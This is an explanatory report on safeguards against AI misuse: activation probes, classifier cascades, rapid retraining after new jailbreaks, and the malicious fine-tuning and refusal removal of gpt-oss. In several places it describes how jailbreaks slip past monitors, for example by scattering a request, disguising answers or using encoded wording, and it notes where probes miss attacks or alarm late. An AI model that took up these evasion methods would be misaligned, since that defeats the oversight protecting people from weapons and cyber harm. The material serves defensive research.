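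| | Probe, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Probe, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Benign chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful traces caught | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Benign traces flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The headline comparison, 93.1% against 72.7%, is for chunks. For whole traces at the same setting, the probe leads by only 1.5 points. At that setting, the two monitors are nearly equal for a company that only needs to know whether a session contains harm, so that it can suspend accounts or send sessions to a human reviewer. The chunk result matters if the company wants to stop the model at the harmful step. At the stricter setting, the probe is well ahead on both chunks and whole traces.

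The comparison favours the probe in one respect. The probe was trained on a million labels from the same judge that labelled the test set, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt at each chunk. Llama Guard had a similar advantage on Meta's own test. A version of Kimi K3 fine-tuned on the same labels might do much better, though it would still be far more expensive to run.

The probe is also less precise within a session than expected from the 5% setting. It flagged 0.8% of the chunks in wholly benign traces, but 21.0% of the benign chunks in traces that also contained harm. Alfano and colleagues looked at some of these and thought many were harmful, which would mean the judge had missed them. Late alarms are another problem, because an agent's commands take effect immediately. Of 2,828 harmful traces, the probe first raised an alarm before the first harmful chunk in 279, during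 it in 1,586, and after it in 795 (more than a quarter). It raised no alarm in the other 168.

On 3,217 benign sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding work, the probe flagged 0.56% at the 5% setting and 0.09% at the 1% setting. If a service had a million sessions like these and 100 harmful ones like those in the test set, the 5% setting would catch about 94 of the harmful sessions and raise about 5,600 false alarms, while the 1% setting would catch 80 and raise about 900. The 1% setting looks like the better choice for most purposes, although the published headline figures use the 5% setting. Kimi K3 raised fewer false alarms than the probe on the SWE-chat sessions, with one at the 5% setting and none at the 1% setting, but it judged whole sessions instead of monitoring them token by token.

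Language models also did slightly better than the probe on single requests outside a session. In a test with 1,000 harmful and 750 benign requests, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the benign ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%.

The probe's main advantage is that it can monitor every token with little slowdown. With 64 simultaneous users, it reduced Beam's output by 0.6% when it ran on a fifth GPU, separate from the four that run Beam. When the probe shared one of those four, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

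### Replaying attacks that had already worked

Alfano and colleagues also tested the probe on attacks by Shade, a red-teaming agent made by Gray Swan. Shade had tried to make Beam carry out 88 harmful behaviours and succeeded in 1,282 of 15,507 attacks, or 8.27%. They ran the successful attacks through the probe at the 5% setting. It flagged 1,171 before Beam began to answer and another 24 during the answer. That left 87, so the estimated attack success rate fell to 0.56%.

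The figure looks less impressive when counted by behaviour. Without the probe, Shade succeeded at least once on 77 of the 88 behaviours. With it, 16 behaviours still had at least one successful attack that the probe missed. Because an attacker needs only one working attack, the count by behaviour is arguably more relevant.

Both figures are for attacks that were not adapted to the probe. Shade had attacked Beam's original safeguards without feedback from the probe, so nothing steered it towards wording that would keep the probe's score low. An attacker who could tell which attempts set off an alarm would probably do better. How much better is unknown, but other defences have a poor record against adaptive attacks.

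It is unclear whether outsiders can download the probe. Alfano and colleagues say that instructions are available for using it with vLLM and SGLang, two open programs for running language models, and they thank a colleague for helping bring it "into the open-source ecosystem". They don't announce a release of the probe's weights or of the traces and labels behind it. A release would help other companies that host Beam, which might otherwise have to build their own monitor, but it would also let attackers practise against the probe in private, as they can with open guard models. Even if the probe were released, people running Beam on their own machines could leave it out.

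### A new probe for every model

The probe works only with Beam, because another model would represent the same text with different numbers. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) asked whether a developer can predict a new probe's quality before collecting its labels. They needed to read the activations of many models of different sizes, so they used 20 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

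Many public safety datasets were unsuitable because a probe could do well on them after seeing only 32 examples. Wu and Wei built six new datasets of up to a million examples each, using pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. One pair matches a request about printing counterfeit banknotes with a benign request about printing stage money.

They measured a probe's error, E, as the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive example below a negative one. With N for the model's size in billions of parameters and D for the number of labels, their results fit two formulas:

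$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \left(0.5 - E(N)\right)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

The first formula gives the lowest error a probe can reach on a model of a given size. The second describes how the error falls from chance (0.5) towards that floor as the number of labels grows. For probes that tell true statements from false ones on the Qwen2.5 models, A is 0.15, α is 0.22 and B is 3,400. With 10,000 labels, the formulas predict an error of about 0.14 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.08 for one with 72 billion. Larger models are therefore easier to monitor with probes, because they have a lower error floor and need fewer labels.

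The constants differ between tasks and model families, so a developer has to fit them on smaller models of the same family. Wu and Wei did this to predict results for the next larger model, and 72% of their predictions were within 0.02 of the measured values. Beam is seven times the size of the largest model they tested and uses only part of its network for each token, so the formulas may not hold for it. Alfano and colleagues found no sign of a plateau at a million chunks, many more labels than the Qwen2.5 probes needed to approach their floor on that task. Locating harm in a long session is much harder than judging one short statement.

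A developer may be able to reuse old traces for a new model by running their text through it to obtain new activations. Alfano and colleagues trained two probes on Beam's activations, one using conversations generated by a DeepSeek model and the other using conversations generated by Beam. On Beam's conversations, the probe trained on DeepSeek's text scored 0.897 and the one trained on Beam's scored 0.926, so traces from another model were somewhat worse but still useful.

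### Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier

Reflection AI tested its probe as the only monitor, whereas Anthropic uses a probe to decide which conversations to examine more closely. Cunningham and colleagues described Anthropic's system in January 2026. It protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 from requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, which can be reused successfully on most harmful requests in a domain.

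The previous version had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. Attackers got past them by scattering a request through a longer, harmless text, or by having the model disguise its answer in a way that made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. In a test with difficult science questions, two of these tricks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues still considered the weakness serious, because the difference between the two results suggested that attackers could find a disguise that reduced accuracy less.

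They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each response together with its prompt. This was more robust but used 50% more compute. To reduce that, they put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it and later replaced this first classifier with a probe. The probe is simpler than Reflection AI's. It takes a weighted sum of the activations from all the model's layers and averages the result over neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd token can't trigger it.

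The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Two monitors in sequence help most when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and that pairing a probe with a text classifier let through fewer attacks than pairing two text classifiers.

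They tested four versions by paying people to attack them, with rewards of up to $35,000. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
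| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute savings are clear, and a refusal rate of one in 2,000 is low. The gain in robustness is less certain. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is a rate of 0.005 per thousand, the lowest of the four, but with a single event the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.028, a range that includes the first system's 0.019. The team also changed some of the questions and rewards between campaigns. Nobody in the last campaign, which took an estimated 1,736 hours, found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

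The paid attackers had not found such a jailbreak for the version with two text classifiers either, but experts outside that programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The result of a red-teaming campaign depends heavily on who takes part and what tools they have.

Cunningham and colleagues warn developers against relying on synthetic tests alone, because a safeguard can overfit to a limited set of cases. They recommend regular red-teaming by people as well. They found that ordinary bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks however good the classifier was, and testing only the classifier would miss these bugs.

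Synthetic tests overstated how well Reflection AI's probes worked on other data. When Alfano and colleagues trained their probe only on traces from the automated red team, it scored 0.937 on new traces from the same source, where 0.5 is chance, but 0.698 on deployment and vendor data. They then replaced part of the training data with deployment and vendor traces, keeping the total number of chunks about the same. The score on deployment and vendor data rose to 0.836, while the score on red-team traces fell by only 0.007. Even the final probe, which was trained on all the data, caught 92.1% of harmful synthetic traces at the 1% setting but only 72.7% of harmful deployment traces.

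## Updating a classifier after a new jailbreak appears

Testing before release never finds every attack, so developers also need a way to respond to jailbreaks that people discover later. They can retrain a guard model on the new attack, much as antivirus companies send out new signatures. Retraining a guard model is much quicker than retraining the main model.

### One example and a thousand variants

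By 2024, attackers were getting past some new defences within hours of their release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore asked how well a developer can block a new kind of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples of it, which is a more modest goal than resisting every attack.

A single example gives a classifier little to learn from, because it shows one wording of the trick applied to one harmful request. Peng and colleagues had an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B, write variants. The model summarised the strategy behind a successful attack, then wrote a new prompt that used the same strategy for a different harmful request. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy, and some failed. In one variant, a request for a bomb became a request for a device to warn the neighbourhood of an emergency. Leaving such failures in the training data, labelled as attacks, may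 teach the classifier to raise false alarms.

The team built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, with six jailbreak strategies and an altered version of each that the defender never sees. The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and the open guard model Llama Guard 2 checked the prompts. The team compared five ways to use the examples and variants.

| Method | How it works | Unseen variants compared with the original strategies |
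|---|---|---|
| Text rules | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a pattern for each attack, and the system blocks any prompt that matches one | Much worse |
| Guard fine-tuning | Llama Guard 2 trains on the attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts | Slightly worse, but the best of the five |
| Embedding classifier | A simple classifier separates attacks from harmless prompts by their embeddings | Much worse |
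| Examples in the prompt | Llama Guard 2 sees the five most similar known attacks each time it runs | Somewhat worse |
| Protective text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a reminder, which the system adds to similar prompts | Sometimes better |

With one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guard model cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on those strategies and by 93.6% on unseen variants. Out of 1,000 attacks that used to succeed, about 4 would still get through with the original strategies and about 64 with the variants.

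Text rules also cut the success rate of the original strategies more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of that protection on the variants, probably because they match specific text that a variant can change. For example, one strategy hides a request in a code, and its variant uses a different code, so the new prompts may have no characters in common with those that the rules match. The Snort rule that looked for one author's boastful word had the same weakness. A fine-tuned classifier can learn a broader feature, such as that the prompt is mostly encoded text.

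The number of variants had a large effect. Without any, the fine-tuned guard model let through 12% of attacks, averaged over original and altered strategies, and with the full set it let through about 1.3%. Replacing the weakest variant-writing model with the strongest cut the attack success rate by about 40%, though not every increase in capability helped.

Refusals of harmless prompts hardly rose, but the test probably makes the method look better than it is. Peng and colleagues measured refusals on WildChat, which was also the source of the harmless prompts in the training data. A company whose customers write differently could get more false alarms. The altered strategies were also fixed in advance, so the results don't show how well the guard model would handle attacks that adapt to it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about the method may find ways to exploit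 it.

Two members of the team worked at Anthropic, which adopted the idea. Anthropic wrote in May 2025, when it introduced stricter safeguards against weapons misuse, that it could fix jailbreaks quickly by generating synthetic jailbreaks similar to those it had discovered and training a new classifier on them.

### Somebody has to notice the attack

Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has sent its answer, even if the developer couldn't block that answer beforehand. They explain that a careful check, such as a review by a person, may be too slow or expensive to run before every answer. In their benchmark, an automatic judge identifies every successful attack. A real monitor will miss some successful attacks, and the developer can't respond to those.

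A detector can keep up with new jailbreaks by training on its own labels, without new human labelling. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own labels for that week's prompts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over ten months, as many as a detector retrained on human labels, while one that was never retrained caught 95.8%. This worked because the jailbreaks in their data changed gradually. When the team tested AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks absent from the data, the self-trained detector caught only 10% of the AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the GCG prompts that had drawn harmful answers.

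Piet and colleagues built a second monitor for such cases. It starts with a prompt that has drawn a harmful answer, separates the jailbreak from the request, and attaches the jailbreak to ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the prompt as containing a reusable jailbreak. It caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the successful GCG attacks. It also flags about 1% of harmless prompts, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts instead of retraining the detector automatically. The monitor examines a prompt only if a moderation tool has already flagged the answer as harmful, so an attacker who gets the model to disguise its answer could avoid it.

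### Sangfor's self-updating guardrail

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, has used a similar approach in a commercial product since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company updates its guard model, which has 1.7 billion parameters and is based on the open-weight Qwen3. Several members of the team work at Sangfor, and the lead author was an intern there, so the paper is a company's evaluation of its own product.

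An update begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm that the guard model has failed in a new way. They look for new jailbreak techniques in customer feedback, internal exercises, research papers and online forums, and need at least 30 examples to start. A new category of harm is harder to spot because the prompts look ordinary. Customers report some of these, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling getting through. The system also searches live traffic by calculating a novelty score for each conversation x:

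$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x' \in N(x)} \left(1 - \cos\left(\phi(x),\, \phi(x')\right)\right)$$

φ(x) is the conversation's embedding and N(x) is the set of its ten nearest neighbours in the training data. The score is high when nothing in the training data has a similar meaning. Sangfor sets the threshold so that only 1% of the training examples would exceed it. The system then groups similar high-scoring conversations and alerts people only to groups of 30 or more.

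Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, they work out rewriting rules from examples of it and apply them to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000. One technique was to write requests in classical Chinese, and the models rewrote harmless requests in that style too. For a new category of harm, every harmless example is a benign lookalike, such as a question about how banks can detect illegal money flows. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1 share the writing, partly because a single model refuses too many of the requests.

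The system next checks the format and label of every example. It turns the staff's description of the threat into specific rules for judging the examples, because a general question about whether a text is harmful may get the same answer for a betting guide and a warning against betting, which use many of the same words. If the threat is a new technique, the system also checks that the batch covers all ten of Sangfor's harm categories and that 20% to 30% of the harmless examples resemble harmful ones.

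The system then uses the deployed guard model to select training data for its successor. The model judges each example eight times. An example counts as hard if the model gets it wrong at least once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or less, and the system keeps all the hard examples. Hard examples tend to share a label. If the model lets gambling requests through, for instance, most of the hard examples will be harmful ones, and training on those alone could produce a model that flags anything about gambling. The system corrects for this by adding easy examples, mostly with the label that the deployed model handles better. For that label, it adds up to half as many easy examples as there are hard ones, and for the other label, up to a quarter as many.

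Sangfor trains a fresh model on the selected data and everything it kept from earlier rounds. What happens next depends on the new model's F1 score, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

- If the score on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new data.
- If the score is at least 95 and no score on an earlier threat has fallen by more than 5 points, the model is ready for release.
- Otherwise, the model gets a round of reinforcement learning, which penalises missed harm more heavily than false alarms.

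After a second failure, people take over.

### What the updates achieved

From April to June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threats, and the system closed 14 of them. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, and the models that write the examples are weak in that language. Before the system existed, staff could handle three or four threats a month. Ming and colleagues report detailed results for six of the 15. The table compares the original guard model with later versions and with the largest Qwen3Guard model, which received no updates.

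| New threat | Original model | After the update for this threat | After all six updates | Qwen3Guard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 21.2 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 55.4 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 63.2 |
| Harmful role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 86.3 |
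| Requests written as equations | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 77.6 |

The guard model kept nearly all of its performance on earlier threats as it was updated for new ones. No threat's score fell by more than 0.6 points between the update for that threat and the final update, and scores on six general safety benchmarks stayed level or rose slightly. Ming and colleagues repeated the sequence of updates with three other base models and saw the same pattern.

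The comparison with Qwen3Guard is less informative because Sangfor's categories follow Chinese content rules. They cover false claims about territory, such as the claim that Chongqing belongs to South Korea, which a guard model with a different policy need not block. The same process could train a classifier to enforce any government's rules on speech, including rules that have little to do with safety.

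A fairer comparison uses three sets of published attacks, which Sangfor did not design. These sets contain no harmless prompts, so precision is always perfect and F1 overstates recall, the share of attacks a model catches. Recall calculated from the F1 scores is 89%, 94% and 86% for Sangfor's final model, up from 60%, 70% and 56% for the original. Qwen3Guard's recall is 44%, 94% and 84%. The updates improved Sangfor's model, but on two of the three sets it only did about as well as Qwen3Guard, a larger open model that had received no updates.

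Ming and colleagues give false positive rates for only two threats, where they also tested different ways of choosing the training data.

| Training data for the new threat | Gambling: harmful caught | Gambling: harmless flagged | Role-play: harmful caught | Role-play: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| All 4,000 examples | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |
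| Hard examples only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| More easy examples on the weaker side | 96.6% | 8.0% | 95.3% | 1.4% |
| More easy examples on the stronger side (Sangfor's choice) | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

The original model already caught 97.4% of the harmful role-play prompts, so the update for that threat mainly stopped it from flagging harmless role-play. Easy examples are worth keeping, but the elaborate selection barely improves accuracy. Training on all 4,000 examples worked about as well, with eight false alarms instead of six on the 399 harmless gambling prompts. The selection's main benefit is a smaller training set, which saves time in every later round because Sangfor retrains on everything it has kept.

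Sangfor's staff built the test sets used to measure these rates. Sangfor also appears to have used the same scores to decide which models to release, which would make these rates somewhat optimistic. The test for dangerous safety advice has only 56 harmless prompts. Ming and colleagues don't report a false positive rate for ordinary customer traffic, where even 1.5% would be a lot. They have published the test sets, so others can check the results.

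### Keeping people in the loop

Sangfor requires a person to confirm each new threat before an update starts. Automatic updates would be faster, but an attacker might then be able to poison the training data by sending misleading prompts.

Some systems use less human review. The guardrail in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updates itself when a prompt looks unusual, and it needed only two update steps to adapt to some template-based attacks. In Sangfor's comparison, however, AdaptiveGuard's detector never reacted to false claims about territory or dangerous safety advice, because those prompts look normal. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for new jailbreak datasets, for example every week or month, and uses popularity as a rough guide to quality, although popularity is weak evidence that the labels are right.

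Automatic updates can also introduce new flaws. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) reports that the guardrail tools AI agents developed for themselves systematically contained hidden vulnerabilities, even when the agents were optimising for safety. Those tools differ from a retrained classifier, but the finding supports testing every update before release.

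### A timeline for one attack

According to Ming and colleagues, an update takes 16 hours, or 24 with reinforcement learning, and needs about two hours of human effort. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. These figures leave out the time before Sangfor has enough examples and the time for release review.

Suppose people use a new jailbreak successfully ten times a day and the monitor detects every success. Staff wait three days to collect 30 examples from live traffic, and release review takes another day. The 16 hours between those two steps come from Sangfor's figures, and the rest of the timeline is assumed.

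| Event | Hours since first use | Harmful answers so far |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor has recorded 30 successful attacks | 72 | 30 |
| Staff have confirmed the threat and described it | 74 | 31 |
| Language models have written the training examples | 79 | 33 |
| The system has checked and selected the examples | 82 | 34 |
| The new guard model is trained | 88 | 37 |
| The new guard model is in use | 112 | 47 |

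If r is the number of successful attacks per hour, the number of harmful answers before the fix is

$$n = r\left(T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{fix}} + T_{\text{release}}\right)$$

If building the fix manually took 90 hours, the gap would last 186 hours and attackers would get about 78 harmful answers. Sangfor's system therefore cuts the time to build a fix by 82%, but the number of harmful answers by only 40%.

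Noticing the attack matters more at this point. If the monitor caught only half the successes, it would need 144 hours to collect 30 examples, and attackers would get 77 answers, almost as many as with the manual process. If staff could start from a single example, as Peng and colleagues did, the gap would shrink to 40 hours and 17 answers. But one example is weaker evidence of a real pattern.

Some attacks will still work after the update. If attackers who had been succeeding ten times a day switch to variants, and the new classifier blocks 93.6% of them (the rate Peng and colleagues measured), they will still succeed 0.64 times a day, or about 19 times over the next month.

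Until an updated classifier is ready, a developer can reduce harm by making the existing one stricter, but this blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic builds a "safety margin" into the cybersecurity classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5, so a request must look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic can widen or narrow this margin, and acknowledges that it blocks many harmless uses the company would prefer to allow. In July 2026 Anthropic released a new version of the model with an improved classifier after a report from Amazon described a jailbreak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The jailbreak got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit.

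### When a fast fix is enough

Fast updates work best against misuse that does a little harm many times, such as gambling tips or scam messages. The total harm is roughly proportional to the number of answers, so cutting that number from 78 to 47 prevents about 40% of the harm.

Speed also reduces the risk of a catastrophe, but perhaps not by enough. Suppose each answer has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

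$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

which is 7.5% for 78 answers and 4.6% for 47. That is a worthwhile reduction, but few people would accept a 4.6% risk of mass casualties from every new jailbreak. Retraining the classifier can't take back an answer that somebody has already saved.

Some dangerous projects take a long time and need repeated help, which gives the developer a chance to interrupt them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low.) If the developer's estimate of the risk is heading above a set threshold, it has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In the paper's simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless,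 and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. A month is therefore fast enough in this example, but the result depends on uncertain estimates of how long people need to complete a dangerous project and how persistent they are.

Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can use at most three answers a day, because the rest of the time goes to other work. Over the 112 hours in the timeline above, that is at most 14 answers. This would be enough for a project that needs ten, but one that needs 100 would stall until the attacker found another jailbreak. An attacker who expects a fix could also ask many questions on the first day and save the answers, although some questions only arise once the work is under way.

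They also suggest ways to test whether fast updates work. A red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on every test question within minutes, before any daily update runs. The developer should therefore update after the jailbreak has worked on a set number of questions, as well as every 24 hours. When jailbreaks are rare, the developer can give edited copies of one to several red-teamers and see how far each person gets before an update blocks their copy.

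Updating the classifier doesn't help if a few answers are enough to cause large-scale harm within days, so the safeguard has to stop the first attempt. Clymer and colleagues say the developer probably couldn't update quickly enough in such cases, and leave the problem open. Peng and colleagues also warn against relying on rapid response alone when a single answer could do serious damage.

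## gpt-oss and what happens to safeguards once weights are public

A developer that runs its own model can protect every user at once by installing an updated classifier, but it can't do this for copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI had to plan for this in August 2025, when it released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which later became the basis for its gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers. OpenAI had trained the original models to refuse harmful requests but expected some people to try to remove the refusals, so before the release it tried to find out how dangerous a modified version could be.

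### Malicious fine-tuning as a test

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would modify. To simulate such an attacker, their team at OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI used the resulting models for measurement and did not release them.

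The assumed attacker is a person or group that understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend more than a million dollars on computing, but can't train a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch.

Fine-tuning could give such an attacker a model that no longer refuses harmful requests and has more skill in a dangerous field. Wallace and colleagues brought refusals of harmful requests close to zero with a further round of training, and general ability held up. To increase the model's skill in biology, they trained gpt-oss to search the web while it worked and to answer expert questions, including finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes a message to find a hidden string.

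OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets a threshold called High. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

### What the tests found

In biology, the team compared the fine-tuned model with a non-refusing version of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. They also tested three open-weight models from other companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

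| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how, in multiple-choice questions | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
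| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. The card adds that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues made this comparison using the released model without browsing, which they considered the fairest match for other models that had not been fine-tuned.

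TroubleshootingBench is the exception, and it may be the most informative of the four tests. Biologists with PhDs wrote down protocols that they had used themselves and that were not online, so no model could have learned the answers from the web. The released and fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss both did significantly better on it than the other open models. The test has only 52 questions, and OpenAI designed it, but the results suggest that the release advanced open models somewhat more than the familiar benchmarks show. Wallace and colleagues allow for a small contribution of this kind, writing that gpt-oss may add "net-new biorisk capabilities".

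Fine-tuning had little effect in cybersecurity. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3. The team also tested models on five simulated networks, which a model has to navigate while carrying out a sequence of steps. No model completed any of them without hints.

Removing refusals and adding web browsing had produced most of the improvement in biology, but neither helped much with the cyber tasks. The original model never refused those tasks, and the fine-tuned model found helpful information online in only 4% of cases. It failed mainly because of ordinary mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach.

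Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws can tolerate that many failures, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably can't.

### A comparison made on one date

The case for releasing gpt-oss was that it was below a fixed threshold and not much more capable than open models that people could already download. The comparison with those models was biased because the team fine-tuned only gpt-oss. This made gpt-oss look further ahead than it was, so the bias strengthens the claim that the release added little. But it also means nobody measured how dangerous the best open model of August 2025 could become with fine-tuning.

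A more serious problem arises when several developers reason this way in turn. Suppose each will release a model if it scores at most δ points above the best open model so far. If that model starts at C₀, then after n releases the best open model can score as high as

$$C_n = C_0 + n\delta$$

With δ at 3 points, ten releases could raise the score by 30 points without any developer taking a step it considered important. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say that developers must also consider the absolute level of risk. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call OpenAI's approach a moving target and object that it relied on the company's own framework, with no outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests.

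Both open and closed models have since become much better at offensive cyber tasks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models trailed closed ones on these tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap for Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published in November 2026, did about as well on three of AISI's new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Neither completed AISI's hardest network. In 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete even an easy OpenAI network unaided, though OpenAI's networks differ from AISI's, so the results aren't directly comparable.

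None of this makes gpt-oss itself more dangerous, and an attacker choosing an open model today would have little reason to pick it. Most of what the 2025 tests found about gpt-oss still holds, though someone could connect the same weights to better tools than the team used. A developer releasing a stronger model needs new tests and can't justify the release with a comparison to the models of 2025.

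### The public challenge

OpenAI also ran a public contest to attack the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. It offered $500,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a data-science competition site, for previously unreported flaws. Entrants had to submit their prompts in a form that let others reproduce the behaviour. The suggested topics included deception, sabotage and cheating on tasks, so the entries are better evidence of how the model itself might misbehave than of whether it would help someone make a weapon.

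Open weights suited the contest because everyone attacked the same model and researchers can rerun a finding years later on an identical copy. That is impossible once a company has replaced or withdrawn a closed model. OpenAI planned to turn the confirmed findings into a public dataset for testing other models. Developers can use such findings to train their next model, but people who have already downloaded gpt-oss-20b keep the version with the flaws.

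### After the download

Modified versions of gpt-oss soon appeared. Özcan and colleagues report that people have published hundreds of copies with the refusals removed, and that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts thousands of such versions of open models overall. These numbers don't show how much harm followed. Many people dislike refusals for harmless reasons, and one popular copy may matter more than a hundred unused ones.

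Copies with refusals removed change who can misuse the model. Adding skill, as Wallace and colleagues did, takes expertise and money. Removing refusals is quicker and cheaper, and only one person has to do it, because everyone else can download the result, including novices who couldn't fine-tune a model themselves. An assessment that considers only how hard refusals are to remove leaves out these novices.

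OpenAI cannot recall the copies of gpt-oss that people have downloaded. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists what a developer can still do after discovering that a released model is dangerous. It can stop offering the download, which slows the spread, and release a safer replacement to draw people away from the old model. But the replacement must be good enough for people to want it, and someone who values the old model for its dangerous abilities has good reason to keep it.

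Anyone running their own copy can leave out a guard model that the developer publishes alongside the weights, just as they can leave out Beam's probe. AISI still considers such tools worthwhile because they prevent accidents, stop some unsophisticated users and save honest companies from building their own. A bank that uses an open model on its website, for example, wants to block harmful requests and will probably install the guard model.

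### Refusals that are weak and refusals that people can remove

Reports on open models often confuse two problems. The first is that some models have weak refusals and give harmful help as soon as somebody asks, in which case the developer could have trained them better. The second is that anyone with the weights can remove even strong refusals. The released gpt-oss refused so consistently that it scored zero on Gryphon Free Response, but after fine-tuning it refused almost nothing.

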